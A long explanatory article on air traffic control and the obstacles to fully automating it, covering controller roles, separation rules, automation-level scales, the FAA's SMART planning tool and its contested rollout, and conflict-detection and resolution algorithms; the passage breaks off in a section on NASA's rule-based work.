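# Why fully automating air traffic control is hard

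## What air traffic controllers do

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in good order between airports. Working on the ground, they watch the traffic, decide which aircraft goes where and when, and give pilots instructions, mostly by voice radio. Pilots must normally follow these instructions. The organisation that runs air traffic control in a country or region is called its air navigation service provider. In the United States this is the Air Traffic Organization, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the United Kingdom it is a company called NATS.

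The FAA handles an average of 44,360 flights a day, with 5,500 aircraft in American skies at once at peak times, according to its *Air Traffic By the Numbers*. The Government Accountability Office's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) gives a figure of more than 80,000 flights a day, which also includes flights under visual rules that had some contact with the air traffic control system. These are mostly small aircraft whose pilots keep their own lookout. Airliners fly under instrument rules, which put them under a controller's direction for nearly the whole trip.

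The work divides into three parts. Tower controllers direct traffic on the airport surface, including the runways, and in the air nearby, largely by looking out of the window. Terminal controllers use radar to direct traffic climbing away from an airport or descending towards one; in the US they work in a TRACON (terminal radar approach control). En-route controllers also use radar, and direct traffic between terminal areas, most of it at cruising altitude. The FAA operates 263 towers, 146 TRACONs and 21 en-route centres.

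### From Atlanta to Denver

The pilot of an airline flight from Atlanta to Denver would first talk to a controller in the Atlanta tower who works a position called clearance delivery. A clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to an aircraft, and this first one gives the route, an initial altitude and the radio frequency to use after take-off. The pilot repeats the main items, which is called the readback, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the pilot misheard "five thousand" as "nine thousand", an attentive controller can catch the error at this point. *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the FAA's rulebook for controllers, lists checking the readback among the duties of the position.

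A ground controller then chooses the aircraft's taxi route and place in the queue, and hands the aircraft to the local controller, who is in charge of the runway. The local controller judges whether the aircraft that has just landed will clear the runway in time for the departing one to take off, perhaps with another a few miles out on approach. Controllers make much of that judgement by eye, but a screen can help where fog or a building blocks the view. According to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026), the agency's new surface display, which plots the positions that aircraft and vehicles broadcast, was working at 100 of a planned 220 airports in September 2026.

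The first handoff, the transfer of an aircraft from one controller to the next, happens soon after take-off. In a handoff between two radar controllers, the first makes the aircraft's symbol flash on the second's display, the second accepts the handoff, and the first tells the pilot to change frequency. Controllers at the Atlanta TRACON turn the flight west, find a path for its climb between descending arrivals, and hand it to an en-route centre.

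Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, a sector can measure a few cubic miles near a busy airport or more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. The flight to Denver crosses many sectors and is handed off to a new controller each time. In a process called coordination, neighbouring controllers agree beforehand where and at what height the handoff will happen, so that no aircraft arrives unexpectedly.

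Near Denver the sequence runs in reverse. The last centre starts the descent, the Denver TRACON fits the flight into a line of arrivals, the tower clears it to land and a ground controller directs it to the gate.

Flow managers may also have had a say in this flight before it left Atlanta. They match the number of flights to the capacity of airports and sectors, hours or days ahead. If forecasters expect storms to halve Denver's landing rate that afternoon, flow managers can hold the flight at its gate, where waiting burns less fuel than circling. They do not keep individual aircraft apart at this stage. The FAA plans to use machine learning in flow management to simulate traffic before the day of departure, according to a May press release (FAA, 2026). The agency's SMART tool is also for flow management.

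### Keeping aircraft apart

Controllers must put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts before every other duty, according to the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*. Their success is measured against the separation minimum, the least distance allowed between two aircraft. In en-route airspace, this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one jet may cross directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart.

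The required sideways gap varies with the place and the equipment. FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* allows 3 miles in terminal airspace within 40 miles of the radar antenna, and 2.5 miles between aircraft lined up for the same runway if, among other conditions, landing aircraft leave that runway within 50 seconds on average. AVweb's *Close, but not Too Close* explains that gaps must be larger with slower radars. A small aircraft landing behind a "heavy" one must stay 6 miles back, because the larger jet's wake can roll it over.

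Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile separation minimum in under twenty seconds. Controllers therefore spend most of their effort on problems that have not yet happened. Suppose the Denver flight, at 30,000 feet, asks to climb to 36,000, and another jet is crossing its path at 33,000. If the controller works out that the two would pass 3 miles apart at the same height in six minutes, that is a conflict, a predicted breach of the separation minimum. If nobody acted and they did pass like that, it would be a loss of separation, an actual breach. The aircraft would still have missed each other by 3 miles, and most losses of separation also end without a collision.

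*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS teaches trainees to work so that the minimum separation will still hold "if no further instructions are issued", which is called ensured separation. In the example above, the controller would clear the Denver flight only to 32,000 feet until the other jet had gone by. The two would then pass safely even if the radio failed, the wind changed, or the controller became busy. Another way is to turn one aircraft behind the other and only then allow the climb. A careful instructor would mark down a plan that relies on the first aircraft climbing fast enough to get above the second, even though it may look just as good on a screen.

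The rules bend in one direction. Controllers may depart from standard procedures and minima when an aircraft has declared an emergency and needs help.

### The sector team

A busy en-route sector usually has two controllers. The tactical controller (the "radar position" in FAA terms) watches the radar picture and talks to pilots, giving them instructions for the next few minutes. The planner (the "radar associate") looks further ahead, talks to neighbouring sectors by landline, settles the heights at which aircraft will enter and leave, and keeps the flight records up to date. When traffic is light, one person does both jobs.

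The FAA states that there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" between the tactical controller and the planner, and ensuring separation between aircraft is the first duty listed for both. The planner monitors the radio when nothing more urgent is going on and must enter into the computer any instruction that the tactical controller gave but did not record. The planner therefore adds capacity and also checks the tactical controller's work, much of it by overhearing and glancing across.

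### What machines already do

Computers have been part of this work for decades. The table sets out the main systems and the part that each leaves to people.

| System | What it does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and satellite-based tracking | Shows each aircraft's position, height and speed | Interprets the picture and acts on it |
| Flight-plan processing | Stores routes and passes them to each sector in turn | Approves and changes the route |
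| Conflict prediction | Compares expected paths some minutes ahead and marks risky pairs | Decides whether to act, and how |
| Conflict alert | Warns that two aircraft are too close or about to be | Gives an instruction at once |
| Arrival sequencing | Works out a landing order and target times | Turns and slows aircraft to fit |
| Datalink | Carries messages between controller and cockpit as text | Decides on the clearance; the pilot accepts or refuses it |
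| TCAS | Tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid an imminent collision | The pilot flies the manoeuvre |

Nearly all the automation controllers use detects, predicts, stores or transmits information. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) found this pattern when it sorted controllers' tasks by how much thought they demand. Machines had almost taken over the simpler tasks, such as finding and displaying an aircraft's position. They helped with planning and resolving conflicts, but the controller still did those tasks and was responsible for them. Datalink has since taken some routine messages off the radio, but the automation of decisions has advanced little. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation automates the controller's decision-making, and that today's tools flag possible conflicts and predict paths without proposing a solution.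 This is slightly overstated, since an arrival sequence is a kind of proposal, but it is true of the central task of keeping two aircraft apart.

The FAA's conflict prediction tool gives a red alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other, and a yellow alert when it predicts a distance between 5 and about 12, according to the FAA definition reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*. Many pairs with yellow alerts will pass well clear of each other, so the controller decides which ones need an instruction.

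Conflict alert works on a shorter timescale and requires an immediate response. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that warnings had appeared on the tower's screens at least 20 seconds earlier and that controllers tried to notify both aircraft. The system had detected the danger, but in those seconds a person still had to notice the warning, understand it, choose an instruction and radio it to a crew, who then had to act on it.

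TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the only system in the table that chooses the manoeuvre itself. It tracks nearby aircraft from on board by querying their transponders (the radio units that report an aircraft's identity and height). In roughly the last half-minute before a possible collision, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must follow it even if a controller has told them the opposite. It acts only after ordinary separation has failed, does not account for routes or landing orders, and withholds its commands close to the ground, where the Washington aircraft collided. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is "extremely successful but also very rigid", with too many false alarms now that aircraft fly closer together than they did in the 1980s. Its successor, ACAS X, which engineers have tested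 in millions of simulated near misses, is designed to reduce those alarms.

### Training and the shortage of controllers

In the US, a recruit with no experience must pass an aptitude test, then medical and security checks. The recruit then attends the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City for 19 days of fundamentals, followed by a course of 37 to 66 days on a particular type of facility. At their assigned facility, trainees study the airspace, practise on simulators and work live traffic alongside an experienced controller, earning approval for one position at a time. Fully certified controllers who move to a new facility have to train again, and they made up about 1,000 of the 4,000 people in training in April 2026.

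Estimates of how long it takes to become a controller depend on the starting point. The FAA says it takes a new hire more than two years, and GAO estimates two to six years from application. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the average at more than five years from the first conditional job offer. The medical stage explains some of the variation, because applicants who needed a further psychological evaluation have recently waited more than two years for a result.

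Few applicants become controllers. GAO found that about 4% of people who applied between 2017 and 2022 started training at the academy. Of those who started, 43% were neither controllers nor in training by 2024. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of FAA controllers fell by 6%, to 13,164, while flights using the system rose by about 10%.

The size of the shortage depends on the target. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets it at 12,563 fully certified controllers, against about 11,000 in post in April 2026, a gap of about 12%. Two years earlier the FAA had put the requirement at 14,633, Cooper reports in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe*, which would make the gap about 25%. Most of the change comes from a new assumption about how much of a controller's time is available for traffic. The controllers' union, which had no part in the plan,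 disputes the new model, according to Flying. Either way, some facilities are well short. The two towers and two TRACONs that handle the imaginary flight between Atlanta and Denver had 225 certified controllers in September 2025, against a combined target of 289.

Overtime fills part of the gap. It rose from 1.7% of hours in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million, and the FAA calls this level unreasonable and a cause of fatigue. The agency also hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, and more than 1,300 graduated from the academy (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*), but most of them are years away from working alone.

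In 2025 controllers spent an average of 4 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. Local managers still draw up the rosters by hand. The FAA, which employs the controllers, estimates that better scheduling software could raise the average to 5 hours and so meet the staffing target without changing how aircraft are controlled. This estimate depends on tired controllers being able to direct traffic for another hour a day.

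Other countries have the same trouble. *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* (John, 2026) reports that on one morning in September 2026, 8 of Sydney Airport's 49 controllers were unavailable and about a third of inbound flights ran late. It also cites a forecast by the training company CAE that the world will need 71,000 new controllers by 2034. A machine that could run a sector is appealing partly because adding another machine would not mean recruiting a person and training them for several years. Airlines also want automation because it would make journeys quicker, which is why Ed Bastian, the head of Delta, told Fortune in April 2026 that air traffic control is the biggest opportunity for AI in aviation.

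## What counts as full automation

"Automated air traffic control" can mean a program that drafts clearances for a controller to approve, one that sends clearances itself while a controller watches, or one that runs a sector with nobody on duty. Engineers have drawn up useful scales for classifying these arrangements, but none of them defines the point at which a machine has replaced the controller.

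### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two MIT engineers, published the best-known scale in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan reworded it with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and most people now use that version. The table paraphrases its ten levels and applies each to the Denver flight's request to climb past the jet crossing at 33,000 feet.

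| Level | What the computer does | The Denver flight's climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes every decision and action | The controller works out the answer from the radar picture |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every height and turn available |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows two: climb to 32,000 feet for now, or turn behind the other jet and then climb |
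| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 32,000 feet |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the clearance by datalink when the controller clicks "accept" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the clearance after 15 seconds unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It sends the clearance and shows the controller what it sent |
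| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | It sends the clearance and keeps a log that the controller can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | It reports only the clearances that it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It sends the clearance, and the controller cannot change it |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the controller is busy with another aircraft and does nothing, the Denver flight stays at 30,000 feet at level 5 and climbs at level 6. From level 7 up, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the controller is told.

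A single automation level can mislead, because a system may automate one part of a task heavily and another not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Today's en-route equipment would score high on the first, fairly high on the second and close to 1 on the other two.

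The National Research Council panel, chaired by Wickens, had used a similar scheme in 1998, with the first two functions merged. It favoured high levels of automation for information, and for choosing actions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it advised going no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4 of the ten. Higher levels would require guarding against controllers losing their alertness and skills, and providing a way to recover if separation failed. The panel also recommended that when a machine suggests a single action, a person should carry it out by hand or voice, because this encourages the person to review it first.

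### Europe's scale

Europe's long-term plan goes past that limit. SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, sorts future systems by the role they leave to the human. At level 0, machines supply information and people do the deciding. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* describes the human's role at the other four levels as follows:

- Level 1, enhanced decision-maker: automation lays out the feasible options and the human makes every decision.
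- Level 2, director: automation works out the best solution, and the human evaluates it, improves it where necessary and has the final say.
- Level 3, supervisor: the human decides which aircraft or tasks automation will handle, oversees it and can override it.
- Level 4, safeguarder: the system runs autonomously under human supervision. When it is at risk of leaving the conditions it can handle, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower.

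The roadmap puts Europe at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 by 2045 for certain phases of flight. Level 2 corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5 on the ten-level scale, so on this timetable controllers will still have the final say in 2035. SESAR's level 4 is well above the level of automation the American panel recommended for risky tasks.

The roadmap also says that operations in those phases of flight will be "fully automated" and that automation will handle both normal and abnormal situations. Yet at level 4 a human still supervises, and takes on a larger role again when the system reaches its limits. Readers could therefore take the plan as a promise either to replace controllers or to keep them.

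### Three questions in one word

Much of the confusion about whether a system is automated goes away if we ask separately who issues clearances, who handles exceptions, and who is responsible for the result.

A controller who reads out the computer's suggestion still issues the clearance. A controller who clicks "accept" also issues it, at least formally. But if she accepts hundreds in a shift without checking any, the computer has in effect taken over that part of her job. At level 6 and above, the computer issues the clearance.

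A computer might clear every routine flight through a sector, with a person taking over when a pilot reports smoke in the cockpit. A lift also runs without an attendant and needs a technician when it sticks, but its passengers can wait an hour. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the person who takes over a sector has to be on duty already, know the traffic and be in practice. Unless one person can cover several sectors, the proportion of labour saved is much smaller than the proportion of flights that are routine.

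Who answers for the result affects the other two. If a named controller must answer for each clearance, she has good reason to check each one, so the computer saves her little work. If the air navigation service provider answers for the clearances, as a railway company answers for its signalling, nobody on duty has to check every clearance as it goes out.

Air traffic control in a given airspace is therefore fully automated if a machine issues the clearances and handles the exceptions, and either the machine or an organisation is accountable for the result. The option of an accountable machine is included mainly for completeness, since it is hard to see what it would mean for a computer program to be accountable. The realistic option is a system for which an organisation is accountable.

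"Exceptions" here means those that arise in flight and cannot wait. Under full automation, technicians could still repair radars, flow managers could still plan the day, and pilots could still refuse a clearance they thought unsafe, as they can now. Full automation need not cover a whole country. If a machine ran one quiet sector alone from midnight to five in the morning, that sector would be fully automated for those hours. A machine that showed every clearance on a screen would be at level 7 rather than level 10, but it would still meet the definition as long as nobody had to act on what the screen showed.

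By this standard, SESAR's level 4 is not full automation, because people deal with whatever falls outside the system's scope. The same goes for ARGOS, the tool that Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre is developing to handle routine flights.

A machine that handled 99.9% of flights would not meet this definition, though most people would call the system automated. At the FAA's volume of traffic, the remaining 0.1% would be about 44 flights a day, at times and places nobody could predict. The cost of keeping people ready for those flights is a large part of what is in dispute, and a looser definition would leave it out.

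### Warnings, vetoes and TCAS

Conflict alert is easy to place. It only warns, so it automates none of the three.

The FAA's runway status lights automate only part of a controller's job. At some large American airports, a computer turns on red lights in the pavement when surveillance data show that a runway is unsafe to enter or cross. A pilot who sees them should stop, even if a controller has given clearance to proceed. When the lights go out, the pilot still needs a controller's clearance, because the system cannot give one.

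TCAS is the hardest case to classify, because for some seconds pilots must follow its commands over the controller's instructions. TCAS picks one manoeuvre and the pilot flies it, which resembles level 4 on the ten-level scale. But at level 4 the computer only suggests an action, whereas the pilot must obey TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On the Airbus A380 and some other Airbus types, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors, which puts TCAS at level 6 or 7. Under the FAA's rules, controllers stop being responsible for separating an aircraft once it starts to follow a TCAS command. They become responsible again when, for example, it has returned to its assigned height or carried out a new clearance.

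For perhaps half a minute, then, TCAS gives the instruction and the controller is not responsible for it. This is far from full automation, because TCAS handles one kind of exception, an imminent collision, and none of the ordinary work. Once the danger has passed, the controller has to deal with an aircraft that has left its cleared altitude and may now be near a third one. ACAS X has the same limited role. TCAS does show that regulators will let a machine overrule a controller when the task is narrow and a person would be too slow.

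### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

In 2026 the US argument over automation centred on the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a tool that gives no instructions to aircraft. In April the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said three companies were working with the government on software to manage flights. According to Travel Tomorrow, he said a controller would be able to resolve a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead, instead of 15 minutes.

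On 22 June the FAA awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a start-up. The contract pays for both SMART and a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services, though news reports often attribute the whole sum to SMART. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the larger system as the new technological backbone of the agency's command center, which manages traffic flows for the whole country. SMART is an addition to that system and uses its data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

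SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed what an airport or a piece of airspace can take, and recommends other routes or times. The FAA currently closes airspace around bad weather in large rectangular blocks, but storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that SMART is meant to show how the weather will develop so that planners can use those gaps. In the same article, former FAA airspace manager Michael McCormick says no other country has a working AI tool of this kind, though Eurocontrol is testing one.

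Specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Managers there decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). SMART is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, and people carry out the action.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres (other FAA figures count 21). By then, the agency said, 180 flights had taken different routes with SMART's help. On average, each spent 10 minutes less in the air and burned almost 80 fewer gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas was 42 minutes shorter.

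These numbers are small, amounting to fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) puts the fuel saved at roughly $62,000. Seven weeks at three airports is too little to judge a 12-year contract for two systems fairly. The savings are also hard to interpret without knowing which routes flow managers would have chosen on their own, since they were steering flights around storms before SMART existed.

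### The dispute over the launch

Most of the objections concerned how the FAA introduced the tool. According to BigGo Finance, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the agency did not consult it on the design, testing or implementation. The heads of Delta and American Airlines backed SMART, although airlines had warned that an abrupt change could cause unnecessary cancellations.

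On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that some frontline staff had heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also raised automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, especially when overworked. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment and whether it had skipped steps to meet the September date. They also asked how SMART performed in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had accepted.

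A White House budget office memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and enough training for operators. The lawmakers also asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in that class. If it had not, or had waived any of the requirements, they wanted to see the written decision.

House Democrats separately asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit on 13 October, partly because they worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem with models that generate text, so how serious this concern is depends on which models SMART uses, which was another question in the 9 October letter.

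The lawmakers wanted answers by 19 October, but the FAA's public response has been general. A week before the letter, Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, said that "a good conversation" with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The agency's standing answer is that specialists check the recommendations and that SMART is a "planning layer". The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* uses that phrase and leaves controllers responsible for separation.

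That is a good answer to anyone who fears that a computer is now directing aircraft, but it doesn't address testing. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, yet the FAA expanded SMART on day 50.

### Did SMART cause the November ground stop?

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 en-route centres, and the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. No investigation has linked SMART to the failure, though the timing raised suspicion. Duffy said that evening that the tool is not connected to the two main computer systems that controllers use (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*), and Air Space Intelligence also denied any link.

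Both had an interest in saying so, and the investigation had barely started. Better evidence came on 1 December, when Bedford told Congress that a technician had installed a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line in El Dorado, Arkansas, setting off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Both accounts place the fault in the network's routers and explain what happened without SMART.

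### Planning flows and separating aircraft

The levels describe how much of a particular task a machine does, and SMART's task is flow management, so raising its level would not lead to a computer running a sector. If the FAA raised SMART to level 7, it would change routes and departure times itself and then report what it had done. Flow management would be far more automated than it is now, but every aircraft would still need a controller to keep it away from the others.

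The word "conflict" adds to the confusion. According to the FAA fact sheet, SMART identifies potential conflicts before they occur, and Bedford has spoken of the "scheduling conflicts" that staff manage every day. A scheduling conflict might be 60 flights due to land in an hour at an airport that can take 40, which is a different problem from two aircraft on crossing paths.

SMART's longer horizon suits scheduling much better than separation. If a jet cruising at 480 knots takes off one minute late, it will be 8 miles behind its predicted position, which is more than the separation minimum. A 1% error in its predicted speed puts it about 7 miles out after an hour and a half, when it has flown 720 miles. A planner can see two hours ahead that a sector will be crowded and move some flights elsewhere. This makes conflicts less likely, but it does not guarantee that any particular pair of aircraft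 will be safely apart.

The two jobs also differ in what happens after a mistake. If SMART's forecast is wrong, a sector may get too many flights, causing delays or a difficult half-hour for a controller who still has to keep them apart. That reduces safety, particularly at a short-staffed centre, so the questions about testing deserve answers. If a machine responsible for separation gives a wrong clearance and no controller is watching, only TCAS and the pilots are left to prevent a collision.

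There is still a reasonable case that SMART is a first step towards full automation, even though planning traffic and separating aircraft are different jobs. If planners remove many conflicts before take-off, the traffic that reaches each sector will be more orderly, and a machine might be able to handle what remains. The SESAR roadmap similarly ties level 2 partly to a move towards trajectory-based operations, in which airlines and controllers work from one shared, continually updated flight path. A machine that separated aircraft would also need much of the data that SMART brings together.

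The weak point in this argument is that planning ahead removes only the predictable conflicts. It doesn't help with a sick passenger, a failed engine or a storm that grows faster than forecast, and the controller's job is hardest when the plan breaks down. Better planning could therefore help a machine issue routine clearances while still leaving people to handle the exceptions.

Others worry that habit could be a first step toward full automation. Ortutay and Funk write that AI is not in charge of flight control, "at least not yet". Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told them the agency must make sure that SMART remains a tool and does not end up doing the work itself. Managers who find the recommendations sound for a year may stop examining them, and level 4 would then come close to level 6 without anyone having decided that it should. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records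 which recommendations its staff accept or override. If it does, a steady fall in overrides would be worth investigating, though it could also mean that the recommendations were improving.

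## Keeping aircraft apart by computer

To run a sector without a controller, a program would have to detect when two aircraft will come too close, then choose an instruction that prevents it. Computers already do the first part, and Carvell and colleagues count more than fifty years of research on the second. The geometry is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty comes from the numbers that go into it.

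### Predicting a conflict

The simplest conflict detector uses the position and velocity of each aircraft, which come from tracking. For two aircraft at the same height, it assumes that both will continue in a straight line at their current speeds, then calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment.

It helps to look at the traffic from one of the two cockpits. Subtract that aircraft's velocity from the other's, and it stands still while the other moves past in a straight line. Call the other aircraft's relative position $r$ and its relative velocity $v$. After a time $t$ it will be at $r + vt$. It is closest when the line between the two aircraft is at right angles to the relative motion, which gives

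$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{v \cdot v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = |r + v\,t^*|$$

Here $t^*$ is the time to closest approach and $d$ is the distance at that time. The dot means multiplying the eastward parts together, multiplying the northward parts together, and adding the two results. If $t^*$ is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. If it is positive and $d$ is under 5 nautical miles, the detector reports a conflict. When an aircraft is climbing or descending, the program also has to project its height, and there is a conflict only if the horizontal and vertical distances are both too small at the same moment.

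Suppose an eastbound and a northbound aircraft, both flying at 480 knots, are 40 and 48 miles short of the point where their tracks cross. The northbound aircraft is 40 miles east and 48 miles south of the eastbound one, so $r = (40, -48)$ and $v = (-480, 480)$. Then $r \cdot v = -42{,}240$ and $v \cdot v = 460{,}800$, so $t^*$ is 0.092 hours, or 5.5 minutes. Each aircraft flies 44 miles in that time. The eastbound one is then 4 miles past the crossing point and the northbound one 4 miles short of it, so they are $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} = 5.7$ miles apart. That is more than 5 miles, so there is no conflict.

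If the northbound aircraft flies 5% faster, at 504 knots, the closest approach comes after 5.4 minutes, with the eastbound aircraft 3.0 miles past the crossing point and the northbound one 2.9 miles short of it. They pass 4.1 miles apart, and the loss of separation lasts about half a minute. A slightly stronger tailwind than forecast would cause such a loss, since an extra 10 knots, about 2%, is enough to reduce the gap to 5 miles.

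The first calculation was correct, but the 5.7 miles was only predicted separation, which depended on both aircraft keeping to their expected speeds. To get ensured separation, a controller could move the northbound flight to a level 1,000 feet below the other until they had crossed. Speed would then not matter, because at 460, 480 or 504 knots the two are still 1,000 feet apart. The plan still relies on the pilot staying at the assigned height, but that is much safer than relying on a wind forecast. The drawback is that if the prediction was right, the northbound flight has descended and climbed again unnecessarily.

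A buffer, such as treating any predicted separation under 8 miles as a conflict, works quite well for a crossing five minutes away. But the error grows with time. A 5% speed error amounts to 2.2 miles after five and a half minutes and 8 miles after twenty. A buffer large enough to be safe at twenty minutes would flag pairs due to pass 12 miles apart, so the computer would turn aircraft that were never in danger.

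Climbs and descents are even harder to predict, because the rate depends on the aircraft's weight, the airline's habits and when the pilot starts. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, compared predictions with a week of real Boeing 737-800 descents over England. The standard performance model got the descent rate wrong by about 1,000 feet a minute on average. Their own model, fitted to local traffic, was still off by 566 feet a minute. That error, if it persisted, would use up the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation in under two minutes.

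### Three ways to choose a manoeuvre

Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 possible headings, and aircraft have about 20 usable levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. Ignoring speed and timing, that gives 92 single instructions for one aircraft and about 8,500 combinations for a pair. Any of these could put an aircraft in the path of a third. Researchers have mostly used rules, optimisation or reinforcement learning to choose among them. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual assumptions behind each approach.

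Rule-based programs copy controllers by using standard answers that experts have written down for standard situations, such as one aircraft catching up with another at the same level. The program matches the traffic to a situation and applies the answer. People can follow the reasoning, and it takes little computing. These programs rely on what Kent and colleagues call "procedural validity", the assumption that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar geometry will be safe. The rules account for wind and slow pilot responses only through the margin the experts built in. In a crowded sector, a turn that solves one conflict may cause a worse one further along.

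An optimiser treats the whole sector as one mathematical problem, searching for the set of paths that scores best on a measure its designers define, such as fuel burned plus a penalty for getting too close. It can plan for every aircraft at once, though the search may take too long in heavy traffic. Unless the designers also model uncertainty, it assumes that the forecast wind is correct and that pilots turn on time. These assumptions are a bad basis for optimisation because the search tends towards plans with no slack. If the penalty applies only within 5 miles, a path that passes 5.1 miles away incurs no penalty and is usually shorter than one that passes 8 miles away. Sector boundaries are easy to write in as limits, but controllers' preferences for orderly flows and tidy headings are much harder to specify, so the paths can look erratic and be awkward to read out over the radio.

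In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly controls simulated traffic, and training adjusts it towards actions that earned a high reward. It therefore learns the simulator's wind, pilots and procedures, whether or not they are realistic. Researchers often simplify the simulator to make training feasible, for instance by giving the program perfect information or letting aircraft manoeuvre without limits. The finished program is hard to inspect. It also tends to issue frequent small heading and speed changes that no crew could follow as voice instructions, although one recent technique combines them into single instructions.

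Another difficulty is that a learned program's performance depends partly on who else is flying. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), learned programs did better when both drone fleets in the airspace used them than when one fleet followed fixed rules. There were still rare collisions, which the researchers suspect happened because in dense traffic one drone's manoeuvre disrupts its neighbours. Such programs may do worse among airline crews, who don't fly as the program would.

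Kent and colleagues are trying to avoid the trade-off with Mallard, a rule-based agent (a program that issues clearances). It works on fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side of the centre line, so aircraft in the left and right lanes are always 7 miles apart. It chooses only lanes, levels and speeds. Before it commits to a plan, it simulates up to an hour of traffic with the expected winds, with different winds, with pilots who respond late, and with a 15-minute loss of radio contact in which every aircraft carries on with its last clearance.

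That last test is a computed version of ensured separation, which makes Mallard the most interesting of these designs in theory. But it is at an early stage. Controllers have talked through its plans, and it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. It also needs a route structure that much of today's airspace lacks.

### Erzberger's algorithms

NASA had a detailed rule-based system two decades earlier. Heinz Erzberger described it in his 2006 paper *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, as part of a plan for a ground computer to send new routes straight to aircraft by datalink, without a controller's approval. He noted that most earlier methods assumed conflicts between two aircraft flying level in straight lines at constant speed, which make up less than half of the conflicts in complex en-route airspace.

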